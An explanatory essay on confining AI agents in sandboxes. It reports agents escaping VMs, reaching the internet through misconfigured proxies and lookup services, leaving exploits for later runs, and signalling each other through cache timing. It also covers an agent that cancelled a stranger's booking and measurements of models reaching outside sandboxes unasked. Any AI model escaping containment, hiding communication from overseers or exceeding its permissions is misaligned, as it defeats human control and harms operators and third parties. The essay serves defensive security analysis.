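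There is good evidence that many of the openings were ordinary. Martin Alderson points to two mistakes in OpenAI's network rules. The company apparently assumed that blocking one type of web request would stop agents from writing to the internet, and it approved a whole cloud-storage domain. OpenAI says that the model that attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests did not need a zero-day or a sophisticated escape. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable hacking software around it, could have escaped in the same way and broken into most networks.

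This is Ptacek's opinion, and the test results give some reason to doubt it. The 2025 models in SandboxEscapeBench never exploited the hardest planted flaws, whereas OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a commercial product. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI says the design of its sandboxes was not the problem in the Hugging Face attack.

Known measures would probably still have stopped that attack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* lists strict network isolation, separate credentials, resource limits, live monitoring and automatic shutdown. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they do not think controlling agents is a solved problem, and they expect it to get harder as agents improve. Naming the missing measure after an incident is also easier than predicting which of many possible weaknesses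 an agent will find.

The weakest claim is that competent companies can reliably apply known practice. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Could the initial sandbox escape (via the Artifactory caching proxy) have been detected with better network monitoring?* points out that Irregular, a well-known security company, tests models for several leading developers. If its tests could be left connected to the internet by mistake, less specialised companies will make similar mistakes.

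CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, describes another example. Researchers tested nine leading models against a sandbox with several layers of hardening. Some of the models discovered that the sandbox's system-call filter did not cover every form of request, and they used this gap together with web tools on the model developer's servers to reach the internet. The Linux kernel's documentation had warned about this kind of gap for a decade, and known practice would have closed it, but the sandbox's builders missed it even though they had set out to build a hardened system.

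### Does isolation only buy time?

The opposing argument starts from the fact that an agent needs outside connections to be useful. Trail of Bits observes that a VM must share some resources with its host, because the user wants to see the agent's screen, move files in and out, and usually give the agent some network access. Operators also keep granting agents more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access is now routine.

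Operators can give up some of these connections. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September 2026, after an agent used a misconfigured address-lookup service to reach an outside chatbot. When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had decided to run it without live internet access, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026). A developer can collect training material in advance, but an agent that answers email or manages a cloud service has to stay connected.

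OpenAI's own tests support the next step in the argument, that a capable agent will find flaws in whatever it can still reach. The company used a large amount of computing power to have agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped from VMs and found new routes to the internet through measurement, logging and login services. They also discovered a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, that could let an attacker run code without logging in. Brotli's maintainers have released patches.

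These results are more troubling than the Trail of Bits test on one researcher's computer, because OpenAI already knew how determined its agents could be. Some tests, however, gave the agents a head start, such as by assuming they had already taken over a host. OpenAI judged its strengthened controls good enough to resume training, and it continues to test them with attacks.

The best reply is that an agent cannot exploit a flaw that does not exist. A model needs a flaw to escape, so each one that defenders remove leaves it with fewer options. InfoQ and Schneier drew different lessons from the Trail of Bits test. Both favour a smaller boundary, but they disagree about whether it can be made small enough.

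*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) raises the more general difficulty that an advanced AI might use strategies humans could not have thought of, which a designer therefore could not block in advance. The 2026 incidents do not yet show this. Recorded Future found that OpenAI's agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks, though the agents combined these techniques independently and kept going through thousands of failures.

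Isolation can be useful even if it only delays an agent. Manufacturers sell safes rated to resist burglars' tools for 15 or 30 minutes, because the owner expects someone to respond to the alarm. Similarly, a sandbox that resists for a day is useful if the run ends after an hour or if someone notices the attack. It is much less useful if thousands of agents can keep attacking it unobserved.

### How much do several layers help?

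Defenders usually respond to doubts about one boundary by adding another. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, each layer fails once in 100 runs, and the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail in the same run is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Over *N* runs, the chance of at least one complete failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the chance in a single run. If *p* is one in a million, the chance over 10,000 runs is about 1%, which many operators would accept.

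Now suppose a shared flaw also opens all three layers at once in one of every 1,000 runs. The operator should expect about ten complete failures in 10,000 runs, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. A fourth independent layer would make the original one-in-a-million failure 100 times rarer but would do nothing about the shared flaw.

Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because an agent skilled enough to break one layer is more likely than average to break the next. If the first of three layers fails in 1 of 100 runs, and each later layer fails half the time when the agent reaches it, all three fail in 1 of 400 runs.

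| Assumption | Complete failures per run | Expected in 10,000 runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each failing once in 100 runs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| The same layers, plus a shared flaw that opens all three once in 1,000 runs | About 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | Over 99.99% |
| First layer fails once in 100 runs, each later layer half the time after that | 1 in 400 | 25 | Almost 100% |

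The failure rates are invented, but shared weaknesses are common in real systems. A VM that holds a container may run the same version of Linux as the host, so both kernels may have the same bug. A network filter on the host offers little protection once an agent controls the host. OpenAI's old environment had several layers that all permitted traffic to the same package service. An operator therefore gains more by adding a layer that runs different code on a different machine under different credentials than by duplicating an existing layer.

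### Discoveries last

The calculation also treats each run as independent, which is reasonable for a part that breaks at random but not for a software flaw. A flaw stays in the code until someone fixes it, and an agent that has found it can tell others.

Suppose again that each of the three layers has a flaw that an agent finds once in 100 runs. If agents keep nothing from earlier runs, they need about a million runs on average to get through all three layers in a single run. If they can leave notes for later runs, they need to solve each layer only once, which takes about 100 runs per layer, or 300 in total. After that, nearly every run could repeat the escape.

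OpenAI's agents came close to this pattern. They posted their findings for others, and on 19 July a later group regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Discoveries can also spread through training, which can reward a model for a trick and make it more likely to try it again, or through a researcher publishing an exploit that every agent with web access can read.

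Some layers may contain no flaw that a particular agent can find, however many times it runs. An operator cannot easily tell such a layer from one whose flaw has not been found yet. A flaw that agents find once in 100 runs has only about a 5% chance of going unfound for 300 runs, but one that they find once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance.

Fixes also last, so detecting the agents' first success can protect thousands of later runs. If staff notice that agents have passed the first layer and repair it before the agents get through the others, the agents have to start again. This is why OpenAI's missed alarms did so much damage.

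### Less code and faster fixes

Removing unneeded code helps protect against undiscovered flaws. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent found a memory flaw in QEMU's display code but could not exploit it because the VM was running without a display. QEMU's developers have since fixed the flaw.

An operator can remove only so much code, because what remains still has to run programs, store files and send packets. Defenders can also use AI models to find flaws in the remaining code before an agent does. They have some advantages over a confined agent, since they can search before the software goes into use, they have the full source code and configuration, and nobody is trying to stop them. OpenAI's campaign and the Trail of Bits test both produced reports that maintainers could act on.

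But defenders have to be very thorough. Suppose the reachable code has 100 usable flaws and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each one. The agent will almost certainly find at least one. If defenders fix 90 of the flaws, its chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten is still 65%. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 10%, so most of the benefit comes from the last ten fixes.

This example is too pessimistic if the defenders use the same model as the attacker, because both will tend to find the same flaws, and any the defenders miss will also be harder for the agent to find. It is too optimistic if the agent has a newer model or more computing power. Companies that confine their own unreleased models can have a model search a sandbox for flaws before they run it there for other work. Users of an older, slowly maintained system do not have this advantage.

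Finding a flaw also does not protect a machine until its operator installs the fix, and Trail of Bits thinks fixes take too long to reach older distributions. Faster discovery could make this worse for a while, since each published fix gives attackers a new clue and maintainers have more fixes to test.

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders, but say the evidence does not yet show whether it will. Recorded Future expects large technology and security companies to benefit most from automated defence, and smaller organisations to depend on services that others manage.

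Because nobody can guarantee software without flaws, CoSAI suggests commitments that an operator could keep. The operator can commit to having no known exploitable flaw in any part of the isolation, and can measure how quickly it installs fixes. Where it can't install a fix promptly, it should name the measure that protects the system in the meantime. These commitments would have covered the weeks-old kernel flaw that Green mentions, but not the zero-days in Artifactory.

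### What a verified kernel proves

Formal verification offers a way out of this race for some software. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do and prove mathematically that the code meets it, instead of searching for mistakes. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, which handles only basic tasks such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves drivers, files and networking to separate programs.

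In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel matched its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof rules out many of the errors behind Linux escapes, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after releasing it. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 system prevents programs from reading or changing data they have no right to access.

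seL4 has also done well in practice. In a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, professional attackers received control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system and could not break out into the rest. That test took place long before current AI agents existed, but a correct proof doesn't become weaker when the attacker improves.

The proof depends on assumptions that an attacker may be able to violate. It assumes that the processor and memory behave as their manuals describe, but Rowhammer and some processor flaws show that they don't always do so. Devices that write directly to memory need separate protection. The original proof also assumed that the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code were correct. The main security proofs do not cover timing, so two programs might still communicate through a shared cache.

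A larger problem is that agents need software written for Linux. An operator can run Linux in a VM on top of seL4, but the programs that simulate the VM's disks and network cards run outside the kernel and need their own proofs. If an agent took over one of them, seL4 would stop it from reaching the rest of the system. This is an improvement over Linux, where a flaw in one driver can expose the whole kernel. But an agent trying to reach the internet might only need to take over the network program.

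The specification also does not cover which connections the operator should allow. If the operator lets an agent send messages to a package service, a verified kernel will deliver them correctly, including any that exploit a flaw in that service.

### Separate machines

In October, OpenAI reported a test that gives operators a new reason to run each agent on its own computer. The company told agents in separate microVMs to exchange made-up secrets without using a network connection or a shared writable file. The agents agreed on a code and sent the secrets through processor cache timing.

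People designed the GPU channels described earlier, but here the agents worked out the method themselves after OpenAI told them to look for one. An operator who needs to keep agents from cooperating can no longer assume that such channels are too difficult for them.

Separate computers close this channel, but they cost much more than microVMs. Disconnecting the computer from every network (an air gap) removes most of the remaining routes, but it also rules out much of the work people want agents to do. People may still carry something dangerous across the gap. For example, they are believed to have carried the Stuxnet worm to computers at an Iranian nuclear site on USB drives. A researcher who takes an agent's files to an ordinary computer creates a similar route.

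### What isolation cannot decide

An agent can cause harm without crossing an isolation boundary. CoSAI describes an Australian case in which a consumer agent built on Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The gym's booking service did not check whether a user was entitled to cancel a reservation. The agent was allowed to use the service, so even a perfect sandbox with access to it would have permitted the same request.

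CoSAI proposes more precise authorisation. The operator would specify whose reservations the agent may change as well as which service it may contact, and something outside the agent would check each request. This would have prevented the gym incident, but precise rules are difficult to write. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, in which between 69% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. Another study in the same review found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers Rashidi reviewed addressed this problem.

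Some decisions about what to allow an agent to do also depend on meaning. An agent that handles a company's email must be able to send messages and attach files. A network filter can check where a message goes, but not whether the recipient should have the information in it.

Messages between agents raise the same difficulty. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green explains that OpenAI's agents had both parts of one, a message that changes what an agent does and an agent that passes the message on. Those agents used a package service, but Green argues that email, Slack or shared documents could carry such messages between personal agents belonging to different people. He says OpenAI researchers have shown models passing on self-copying instructions, though he knows of no case outside tests.

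A company can respond by removing the shared service, as OpenAI did in its research environment. This is harder for personal agents because no single operator controls all of them, and each owner has good reasons to let an agent read messages from other people. The instructions could spread even if every sandbox worked as designed.

### Why add monitoring and better-behaved models?

For these reasons, many people who want stronger isolation also want operators to watch what agents do and developers to train models that respect their limits. They disagree about how much emphasis to give each. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that further investment in controlling agents will achieve more than further investment in alignment. Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as alignment failures, and fear that future agents will learn to hide their reasoning. Forrester, a research company, criticises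 OpenAI for relying on the sandbox while running models with reduced safeguards and pushing them to overcome obstacles.

Anthropic has begun to measure how often models leave a sandbox without being asked. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved much less often than earlier models. Anthropic also used the test to tune an automatic check on agents' actions. Separately, simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

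That is a large improvement for little effort, but even with the full 96% reduction, models would still reach outside in roughly 1% of such cases. The rate in ordinary work should be lower, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting. But a more capable model might need fewer attempts to do serious harm.

One model's good behaviour is also weak evidence that the next will behave well. CoSAI notes that safeguards differ between developers and versions, and that anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away. An operator who runs a model with its safeguards removed has to build a sandbox that will hold when the model tries to escape.
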